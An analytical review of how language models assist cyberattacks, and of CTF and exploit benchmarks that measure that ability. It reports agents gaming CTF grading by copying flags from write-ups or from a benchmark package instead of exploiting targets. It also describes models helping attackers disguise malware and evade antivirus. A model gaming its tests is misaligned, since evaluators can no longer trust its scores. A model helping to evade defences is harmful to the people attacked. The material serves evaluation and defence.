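Investigators who have neither the conversations nor the planning files have to judge from the code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) does this for CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two kinds of malware that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in CANFAIL explain that certain blocks of code are unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times, which has nothing to do with its purpose. Google's analysts concluded that a model had written this code as a decoy to make the malicious parts harder to notice.

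Attackers put CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM to real use, but the decoy code in these programs only has to look ordinary. The analysts don't specifically attribute the malicious parts to a model or report what damage the malware did. The two programs are therefore evidence that models help attackers disguise malware, which is easier than writing the whole program.

Google's analysts used similar clues to conclude with "high confidence" that a model had helped to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Criminals planned to use it widely to get past the second step of a login once they had a valid password. These clues are better evidence that a model took part than of how much it did, because people can also have a model tidy up and document code they wrote themselves.

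Google found the exploit early and may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' errors in implementing it had probably also interfered with its use. The exploit described as "working" in the headline could therefore have been unreliable in practice.

### Getting past defences, and doing damage

A criminal described in Anthropic's 2025 report used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. The criminal also used it to try to hide an existing networking tool from Microsoft's antivirus software. When early attempts failed, Claude Code suggested other ways to hide the tool.

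A year later, a more capable group had automated this kind of rewriting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. The human operators intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos-class models in any of the report's cyber cases, so the group did this with less capable models.

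This is the most direct evidence in these cases that a model can help malware survive defences. It also weakens Hutchins's argument that it hardly matters how fast attackers write malware, because this group kept rewriting its malware during its operations.

His other argument, that changing a program's appearance does little to get it past defences that watch its behaviour, still limits what the case shows. Anthropic's warning is mainly about static detection, which recognises malicious files without running them. Anthropic also claims only that "at least in theory" capable attackers can now get around traditional detections faster than defenders can create them.

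The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took mail records from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The attackers got the identity records with stolen passwords and the mail records by misusing a legitimate sign-in process. They also used malware to steal passwords and control computers. Anthropic doesn't separate what the malware contributed from what the group achieved in other ways, so the size of the thefts is a poor measure of how well the malware worked.

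### Malware that uses a model while it runs

In most of these cases, the model was used only before the malware reached the victim. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) discusses malware that uses a model after reaching the victim. Nicholas Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic, and he tells readers to consider his job when weighing his opinions.

Carlini starts from ransomware, which is how criminals have usually made money from malware. Ransomware treats every victim alike, so the attacker doesn't need to know what is in the files. A language model could instead read every file on a computer and look for something the owner would pay to keep secret, such as an affair or a lie on a job application. Few people have any particular secret, but he thinks nearly everyone has one of some kind. The model could then write a blackmail letter for that person.

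Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have concentrated on widely used software because finding a flaw takes skilled people a long time and is profitable only if there are many victims. They argued that if a model can cheaply find easy flaws in thousands of less popular products and tailor the attack to each victim, smaller targets become worth attacking.

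Carlini points out that models could do harm in this way even if they never become much better than the best human attackers. In his blackmail example, a person could write or buy the malware, and the model would only have to read files and write letters. A model could therefore make malware more profitable even if it failed every coding interview.

The argument depends on the model recognising secrets correctly, because a victim would have no reason to pay if it mistook a draft of a novel for a confession. It also depends on people keeping evidence of their secrets on their computers. But a failed letter costs the attacker very little, so the scheme could be profitable even if only a few victims paid.

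In November 2025, Carlini wrote that recent malware had already begun to do this. The extortion campaign in Anthropic's 2025 report is similar. The criminal used Claude to analyse stolen financial records, choose ransom amounts of $75,000 to $500,000 and write a separate demand for each victim. The victims were organisations, though, and the criminal directed Claude Code himself, whereas Carlini describes malware that does the work automatically on an individual's computer.

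Google's analysts have found malware that does call a model while it runs, though for other purposes. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Google's Gemini model a description of the screen's contents and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. Because the malware depends on an outside service, the provider can intervene, and Google disabled the assets behind the operation. PROMPTSPY's operators had prepared for this by including a way to replace its access keys remotely.

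HONESTCUE relies more on the model's programming ability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that the malware requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it on the victim's computer. The code is meant to download and start another piece of malware. Google's analysts thought HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. They had not yet seen experiments like this bring revolutionary change.

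Reliability matters much more for malware like HONESTCUE than for malware that a criminal can test in advance, because nobody is there to correct a bad script. If a program needs five scripts from a model, and each works or fails independently, all five will work 59% of the time at a 90% success rate, which was GPT-5's rate on AWS in Netskope's test. At 50%, GPT-4's rate on VMware Workstation, all five will work only 3% of the time.

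## Capture-the-flag challenges as a measure of hacking skill

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) test whether a model can find a flaw in someone else's software and use it. A model can write a malicious program without finding such a flaw. People play CTFs in hundreds of competitions a year, and researchers have collected old challenges into benchmarks for language models. Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic relied heavily on such challenges to judge their models' hacking skills.

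### How a challenge works

Whoever writes a challenge plants a weakness in a small piece of software and hides the flag where players should be able to reach it only by using that weakness. In a 2023 challenge called target_practice, the program reads a memory address from the player and runs the code there. It also contains a routine that prints the flag, so the player has to find the routine's address in the program file and type it in. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes an agent that solved the challenge this way with a short script.

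OpenAI used five categories of challenge when it tested deep research, its web-browsing model:

- Web: the player breaks into a vulnerable service over a network.
- Reverse engineering: the player works out how a supplied program operates in order to find its weakness.
- Binary and network exploitation, or "pwn": the player finds inputs that make a running program give up the flag. The target_practice challenge belongs here.
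- Cryptography: the player gets past the encryption that protects the flag.
- Miscellaneous: this covers everything from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

OpenAI gave the model a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system with common hacking tools already installed, and a harness for running commands. Other evaluators provide fewer tools. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents had only a command line, Python and a way to submit answers. They could submit up to three answers per challenge, and a program checked each for the correct flag.

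Evaluators report the results in different ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI also reported pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. If each attempt at a challenge succeeds independently with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12. Pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target. It is less suitable for an attack on a live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

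Like an interview problem, a CTF challenge is small, has a known solution and is quick to check. But an interview problem such as Sort Colors gives the programmer a specification to meet, while a CTF player has to discover how to make someone else's program misbehave, which a good programmer may never have practised.

A coding interviewer can test a candidate's program directly by running it, but a CTF grader checks only the flag. The flag is indirect evidence that the player exploited the weakness, so an agent that copies it from a web page still gets full marks.

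### Answers on the web

OpenAI's February 2025 results for deep research show how much this can matter. OpenAI tested deep research, with and without web access, on more than 100 public challenges. Each challenge had at least a rough solution guide, and an in-house expert sorted them by the skill required.

| Level | Pass@12, no browsing | Pass@12, browsing | Pass@1, browsing | Pass@1, browsing, without contaminated attempts |
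|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI found that in many attempts with browsing, the model had come across crucial steps or complete flags in write-ups, the solutions that players publish after a competition. Browsing seemed to help a great deal when these attempts were counted, especially on the collegiate challenges. Removing them cut the pass@1 score by about two-fifths on professional challenges and by nearly a third on collegiate ones.

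The remaining attempts scored about the same as attempts without browsing, so OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent benefit of browsing came from contamination. Removing attempts can distort a score, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the write-up. Attempts without browsing don't have this problem, so they are a useful check. Both scores may still include solutions that the model learned in training.

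The professional scores also show why pass@1 and pass@12 aren't interchangeable. If every attempt at a professional challenge had a 29.6% chance of success, deep research would have solved nearly 99% of the challenges at least once in 12 attempts. It solved 70%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some challenges, while it failed all 12 attempts at the others.

Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in a different benchmark. They added web search to an existing agent and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. The agent solved 24.07% of the challenges, up from 12.59% without search. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly from an outside source. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and read the one it needed.

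Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions in 2025 to get challenges with no published solutions. The agents shared one team account, and CTFusion forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the agents barely affected the competition. Three models, each in two harnesses, solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the older challenges in NYU CTF Bench. In both cases, the agents had three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

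The live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using the difficulty weights on CTFtime, a website that tracks CTFs, and found them broadly similar, but they acknowledge that the weights are crude and that their comparison can't separate difficulty from contamination. A control group like the one used with LiveCodeBench might have helped, but the training data of all three models extended past 2023, so any of them could have seen solutions to any of the older challenges.

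Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use anything they already knew about a challenge, and the number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. They read this as a sign of contamination, but it is weak evidence. An instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and this one may have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 10% of the time.

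The low live scores are also out of date, because they come from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 agents could reliably solve some kinds of challenge in live competitions. They still could not reliably solve others, including cryptography that needs new mathematics, unusual custom-built logic and race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the precise timing of events. Agents in a live competition can't copy a published solution to the same challenge, so contamination explains only part of the models' CTF scores.

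### Flags without an attack

An agent can also get a flag without attacking anything if the challenge's author left it in plain view. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents took shortcuts of any kind. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The agents got 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

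Their auditing method, CTF-ABACUS, uses a language model to label every command in the record of each attempt with a stage of an attack. It then looks for the first step that exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. A solve counts as genuine if the exploit came first and the flag then came from the target. By this standard, 72.9% of the flags came from genuine solves, with a range of 62% to 87% depending on the benchmark.

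For another 10.9% of the flags, the agent worked out the answer by reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. All six models solved a reverse-engineering challenge called rev-76 this way. Working out a password by reading a program's code shows real skill, so it seems harsh to treat these flags as failures.

The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The challenge had exposed the flag in 151 cases, while contamination, where the agent recalled or looked up the answer, accounted for only 17. But CTF-ABACUS still counts a solve as genuine if the agent remembers the method from a write-up and then carries it out, so the audit probably understates how much contamination helped.

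Two of the shortcuts followed failures in the test setup. On a challenge from Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level CTFs, Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target and instead took the flag from the write-up in the organisers' public code repository. On another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to run, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the right flag anyway. Neither attempt tested whether the model could carry out the attack.

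When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are probably percentage points, because the totals imply an overall fall from about 76% of usable attempts to about 55%. The ranking of the models also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. All six models lost similar amounts, so some of the reordering may have been among models whose scores were already close.

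The audit has its own sources of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the cases, and the percentages above come from Opus 4.8's judgements, although it was also one of the six models tested. Security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of those that found no exploit. People also decided all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

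Even when a check correctly finds that an agent ran no exploit, the agent may have been able to run one, because it doesn't need to attack the target if it can read the flag directly. Verified scores are therefore better for checking claims of skill than for ruling skill out.

### What a challenge leaves out

Suppose that an agent has found the planted weakness and exploited it without help. OpenAI warned in 2025 that even this says little about real operations. A CTF player attempts one well-defined task at little or no risk, usually has a hint, and knows that there is a vulnerability. According to OpenAI, real operations also require an attacker to:

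- chain several vulnerabilities together over a long sequence of steps;
- work under constraints, such as defences to evade and restrictions on the system or network;
- use an understanding of the situation to choose actions that serve a goal;
- pick out the important weaknesses from many unimportant ones.

OpenAI judged that most challenges cover only a small part of any one of these. It planned to build a cyber range, a simulated network, to test whole operations.

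Most of the list concerns a whole attack, but knowing that a weakness exists is also a large advantage to someone who only wants a working exploit. A CTF player can keep looking because they know there is a flaw to find. Much of the software that an attacker examines may contain no flaw they can use, so they have to decide when to give up.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this guidance by putting 40 web challenges on one machine and leaving the agents to discover the services, choose among them and decide when to move on. Gemini 3 Pro found the most correct flags, 11, and the other five models found between 5 and 8. The scores also depend on how hard the challenges were and on the budget for each service, so they don't show how much the search held the agents back. All 40 services had a vulnerability, so the agents were still always right to expect one.

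### Where the newest models stand

Cybench contains 40 challenges from four competitions and is widely used by AI developers. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of its challenges to more than 80% in two years. At that point, the top two systems had solved 28 and 27 out of 33.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge it tried, on every attempt. Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its figures for older models may differ from those it first published.

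Scores on Cybench still vary greatly with the conditions of the test:

| Source | Model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milner and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.5 | $3 limit per attempt | Flag in 36% of attempts (median across models) |
| *CT0* | GPT-5.5 | Three attempts, up to $40 per challenge | 27 of 33 challenges (82%) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Ten attempts at each of 35 challenges | 100% of attempts |

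The models differ between rows, but GPT-5.5 appears in the first two. A bigger budget, more attempts and a different harness probably explain much of the gap between its scores there, and failed connections may have lowered the scores in Milner and colleagues' tests. A low CTF score can therefore reflect weak elicitation, meaning the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance.

Evaluators can also make Cybench harder again by changing the rules. A second mode splits its 40 challenges into 171 guided subtasks. *CT0* allowed one attempt at each subtask with a small budget, and its strongest comparison model scored 56.1%. These rules spread out models' scores again, which helps researchers measure progress in small models, but they don't require any harder hacking.

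The full challenges no longer show which of the strongest models is ahead. Epoch AI partly blames nearly saturated benchmarks for early confusion about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. The released version was much better at developing exploits, but both models already scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people used to compare them.

Anthropic wrote in April that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, and that it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all. The change shows in its system cards. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 had separate sections for web, cryptography, pwn, reverse-engineering and network challenges, as well as Cybench. In September 2026, the summary of cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed four evaluations, including graded tests of exploit development, but no CTF benchmarks.

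OpenAI has made a similar shift in what it publicises. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, cites a score of 100% on ExploitBench, an exploit test, as its cybersecurity result. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. Capture-the-flag challenges that plant a weakness in a small program can't test that claim.

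Recent scores on professional CTFs are harder to establish. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) reports a score of 88% for that model, but the figure is second-hand and comes from a cryptocurrency news site. The article also infers from the score that GPT-5.4 can plan and carry out cyberattacks on its own, without accounting for anything on OpenAI's list.

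CTF-style tests can still be useful for weaker models, because a model that fails easy challenges under good conditions is unlikely to manage harder ones. To compare the strongest models, evaluators need targets that were not built as challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones, the most difficult group.

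## Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

When a company publishes a security update, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The comparison often reveals the flaw, but turning the flaw into an exploit has traditionally been slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

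Several recent benchmarks test whether models can do this work. Most use accidental flaws in real software. Unlike the planted weakness in a CTF challenge, such a flaw may be impossible to exploit.

### The stages between a flaw and control

Many serious flaws are mistakes in how a program uses memory, like the buffer overflow in the puzzle that ChatGPT solved in 2022. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the exploitation of such a flaw in a web browser into five stages:

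1. Reaching the faulty code: the attacker finds an input that makes the program run the lines containing the mistake.
2. Triggering the fault: the attacker creates the unusual conditions in which the mistake has an effect. The program often crashes.
3. Gaining limited access to memory: the attacker controls what the program reads or overwrites, but only in one part of its memory.
4. Escaping the internal barrier: the attacker gets access to the rest of the program's memory.
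5. Running code: the attacker makes the program carry out instructions of their choice.

A crash usually means that the operating system stopped a program because it tried to use memory in a forbidden way. An attacker who can crash a server repeatedly can keep it out of service, but a stopped program can't leak files or run the attacker's code. To achieve either of those, the attacker has to replace the accidental damage to memory with precise changes that keep the program running.

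Modern defences make those changes harder. The operating system can place a program's code and data at different addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. They may need a second flaw to find out. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single flaw often allows only reading or only writing memory, and that neither is much use alone when all the defences are on.

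V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, has a further barrier called the heap sandbox. It confines a page's data to one area of memory, so an attacker who corrupts that data still can't reach the rest of the program.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an input that crashed only a developers' version of V8 with extra checks. In the ordinary version, it produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying bug, gained access to memory and eventually ran its own code. The researchers had switched off several defences, including the heap sandbox. When they switched them back on, the model could no longer run code.

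### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to find out how far a model gets through these stages. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, which also runs in Microsoft's Edge browser and in many servers. Google has patched all of them. The test uses V8 as it ships, with its normal defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, so exploiting them is a fair sample of work that professionals find hard.

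For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch, so ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw. Even the first stage mostly involves reading the patch, which shows the lines that changed. Many patches also include a test that demonstrates the fault.

Lee and Brumley split the five stages into 16 abilities, and a program checks each one. To earn credit for a crash, the model must submit an input that crashes the flawed version but not the patched one. To test memory access, the checking program hides a random number and sees if the exploit can read it. The program repeats the memory and code-execution checks three times with different memory layouts, and the exploit must pass every time.

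This design prevents some kinds of cheating. In an audit of 615 attempts, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, and none earned credit. No language model judges the exploits either, so an exploit can't get credit just for looking convincing.

Each attempt has a limit of 300 turns. In each turn, the model thinks and then uses one tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a time limit would penalise models that run on slow servers, and a spending limit would penalise expensive ones. They tested nine models and gave each three attempts at every flaw. The table shows for how many flaws each model reached each stage in at least one attempt, with all models using the same plain harness.

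| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered fault | Limited memory access | Access beyond sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
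| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight public models nearly always reached the faulty code, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on two flaws. The unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws, so the task was possible within 300 turns, and the test's difficulty can't fully explain why the public models failed.

Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the public models, because failed attempts didn't cluster at the turn limit. This is reasonable evidence, although some models stopped before reaching the limit. Lee and Brumley also claim that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures show a smaller increase. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically first gained access to memory by about turn 40 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

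Some of Mythos Preview's exploits were better than the published ones. For one flaw, the exploits people had written worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee had once discussed with another researcher and dismissed as too complex.

Accounts differ on who ran these tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and that Lee and Brumley then checked the results. The tests were graded automatically, so whoever ran them had little room to judge the results favourably.

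An exploit that reaches the last stage still isn't a finished attack. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over a single browser tab, and it needs to work on only one known version of V8. Lee and Brumley leave out the work of making an exploit reliable on computers whose exact version is unknown, hiding it from security software, and keeping access afterwards.

### What a count of crashes would have shown

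If Lee and Brumley had graded each flaw pass or fail and counted a triggered fault as a pass, Mythos Preview would have scored 90%, GPT-5.5 66% and Opus 4.7 59%. A reader might have concluded that several public models could exploit most known flaws in Chrome, and that Mythos Preview was only moderately better.

The eight public models triggered the fault in 135 of 328 combinations of model and flaw (41%). None of those 135 led to code execution in the plain harness. Mythos Preview triggered the fault on 37 of the 41 flaws and ran code on 18.

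Ranking models by crashes also puts some in the wrong order. Kimi K2.6 triggered more faults than GLM 5.1, but of the two, only GLM 5.1 gained any access to memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered slightly fewer faults than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but gained access to memory on more flaws than either. One reason may be that some V8 flaws make the program produce wrong results without crashing, so a model could make progress on them and still fail a crash test.

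A test that counted only code execution would have the opposite problem. All eight public models would score zero in the plain harness, and nobody could tell that five of them had gained some access to memory. Those partial results are an early sign that a model is getting close to code execution.

Xiao and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found a similar gap between crashes and exploits when they gave models 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview turned 14 of them into crashes and 8 into working exploits. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, produced 11 crashes but only 2 exploits. As in ExploitBench, the target was the engine without the rest of the browser.

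They then tested 21 flaws in the core of Windows, and the models had to work without the source code. Microsoft published all of these flaws after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them and took full control with 8. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but never took control, although it came close several times. Mythos Preview's crashes cost about $2,200 in computing fees, and its full exploits cost $15,700. At about $2,000 per exploit, many more people could afford to attack computers that haven't been updated.

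### The model and its harness

The results in the table come from the plain harness, but Lee and Brumley also tested two other set-ups. In one, the harness sent the model reminders, for example to submit what it had so far or to continue if it stopped early. In the other, which they tried only with GPT-5.5, the model worked inside OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

Reminders helped GPT-5.5, which gained limited memory access on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8, but its connection also failed about three times as often, so the reminders may not explain the whole drop. Mythos Preview ran code on 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without. Cheng and colleagues report a total of 21 across both set-ups, but that total combines six attempts at each flaw instead of three.

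With Codex, GPT-5.5 ran its own code for the first time, on one flaw. It had already shown every other ability on that flaw in the plain harness, so Codex helped it complete the last step. Codex also cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10.

Later summaries report better results for GPT-5.5 than the paper does. Cheng and colleagues, citing the ExploitBench leaderboard, count two flaws on which a model other than Mythos Preview ran code. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, gives the same number for GPT-5.5. That number may include runs added after the paper. Bugcrowd also claims that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox about half the time. In the paper, it did so on at most 2 of 41 flaws in any set-up. With reminders or Codex, the share of flaws on which it gained access *inside* the sandbox was closer to half.

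The model mattered far more than the harness in this test. Using Codex as the harness added code execution on one flaw, whereas Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 with the plain harness. But Lee and Brumley tried only one maker's tool with one model, and neither Codex nor the plain harness was built for writing exploits. An attacker with a specialised harness might get more out of a public model.

### Different definitions of success

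Other benchmarks use the word "exploit" more loosely or measure a different kind of exploit. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw from a written description and the program's code. The agent succeeds if its input triggers the fault, so *CyberGym* measures roughly the second stage of Lee and Brumley's ladder. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also tests finding flaws and writing patches.

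*CVE-Bench* (2025) and *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) use flaws in web applications. An agent that exploits one might steal a database or read a private file. Lee and Brumley point out that such exploits usually take a single step and don't require the careful work with memory that a browser exploit does.

ExploitGym is closest to ExploitBench, but it is larger and covers V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw. To succeed, it must run code without authorisation and use that access to read a flag. A language model then judges whether the agent used the intended flaw.

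| Benchmark | Size | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | Description and code | An input that triggers the flaw |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical web flaws | A running web application, with or without a description of the flaw | A harmful result, such as stolen data |
| BountyBench | 40 web flaws that earned rewards | Depends on the task | Separate passes for detecting, exploiting and patching |
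| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Code, description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws | Code, description and patch | Up to 16 abilities, each scored separately |

Because of these differences, the same two models can score close together on one test and far apart on another. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws and Mythos Preview on 157. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports their CyberGym scores as 66.6% and 83.1% and describes CyberGym as a test of the ability to "exploit" flaws, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

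CVE-Bench shows that a model can be good at one kind of exploit and poor at another. *CVE-Bench* reported success rates of at most 12.5% in March 2025, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet by Cheng and colleagues' account, the strongest models that month could barely develop exploits. These claims can both be true if the 90% is for web applications and Cheng and colleagues are describing programs such as browsers. The 90% comes from the first version of CVE-Bench. An audit found problems with how that version judged success, and its developers have since changed the rules twice.

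ExploitGym's results depend heavily on which successes count, even within a single test:

| Model | Captured the flag | Also used the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

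Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same if every captured flag counts. For many of those flags, the models found and exploited a different flaw in the same program, sometimes after deciding that the supplied one was unusable. The different flaw would serve an attacker just as well, but Wang and colleagues exclude these cases from their main score to compare models on the same flaws.

The last column probably understates what the models can do, because with defences on, Wang and colleagues retested only the flaws that a model had already exploited without them. Each model also had only one attempt per flaw and a two-hour limit. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

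The judging is less certain than in ExploitBench. Wang and colleagues had people check 58 verdicts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human reviewers on all 58, and one based on Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. Both errors favoured the model being tested. Only the Opus 4.6 judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so those two results may be slightly too high.

Scores also differ between reports. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are 13% of ExploitGym's flaws, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95% for the same model. More time, a different harness or a different rule for success could explain the gap. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that tests like these don't share a common scale and can't be used to estimate how likely real attacks are.

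### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Before ExploitBench and ExploitGym existed, the main evidence about Mythos Preview's exploits came from Anthropic. In their April 2026 report, Carlini and colleagues compared it with Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

The target imitated one part of Firefox and lacked the outer sandbox that separates a browser tab from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had earlier described Claude's Firefox exploits as "crude" because the full browser's sandbox would have contained them. The figure of 181 is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model could take over a real browser.

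Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, without telling them where any flaw was. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but gained control of a program only ten times. Opus 4.6 never gained control of one.

The report also describes exploits against complete systems with their normal defences on. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control. But this flaw was unusually easy to exploit, because the defences that would normally have stopped the attack did not cover that part of the system.

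Linux was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. Carlini and colleagues also gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked promising and exploited more than half of them. In a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs, so some of this success came from other people's work.

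Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April, because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details of the rest. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents, which will later let it prove that it had them at the time, but not that the exploits work. Results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose builders published their methods, support Anthropic's main claim that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than earlier models.

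### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after Lee and Brumley's paper. By then, the flaws and many write-ups about them had been public for some time. Lee and Brumley's random checks stop a model from reusing a finished exploit with fixed addresses, but a model can still apply a method it has read about.

OpenAI shared this concern and built a new test using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 39.0% for Astra on this test, according to a commentary on the launch. Contamination may explain part of the fall from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder. The new score must be some kind of average, since 39.0% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number, and it may not be directly comparable with the original score.

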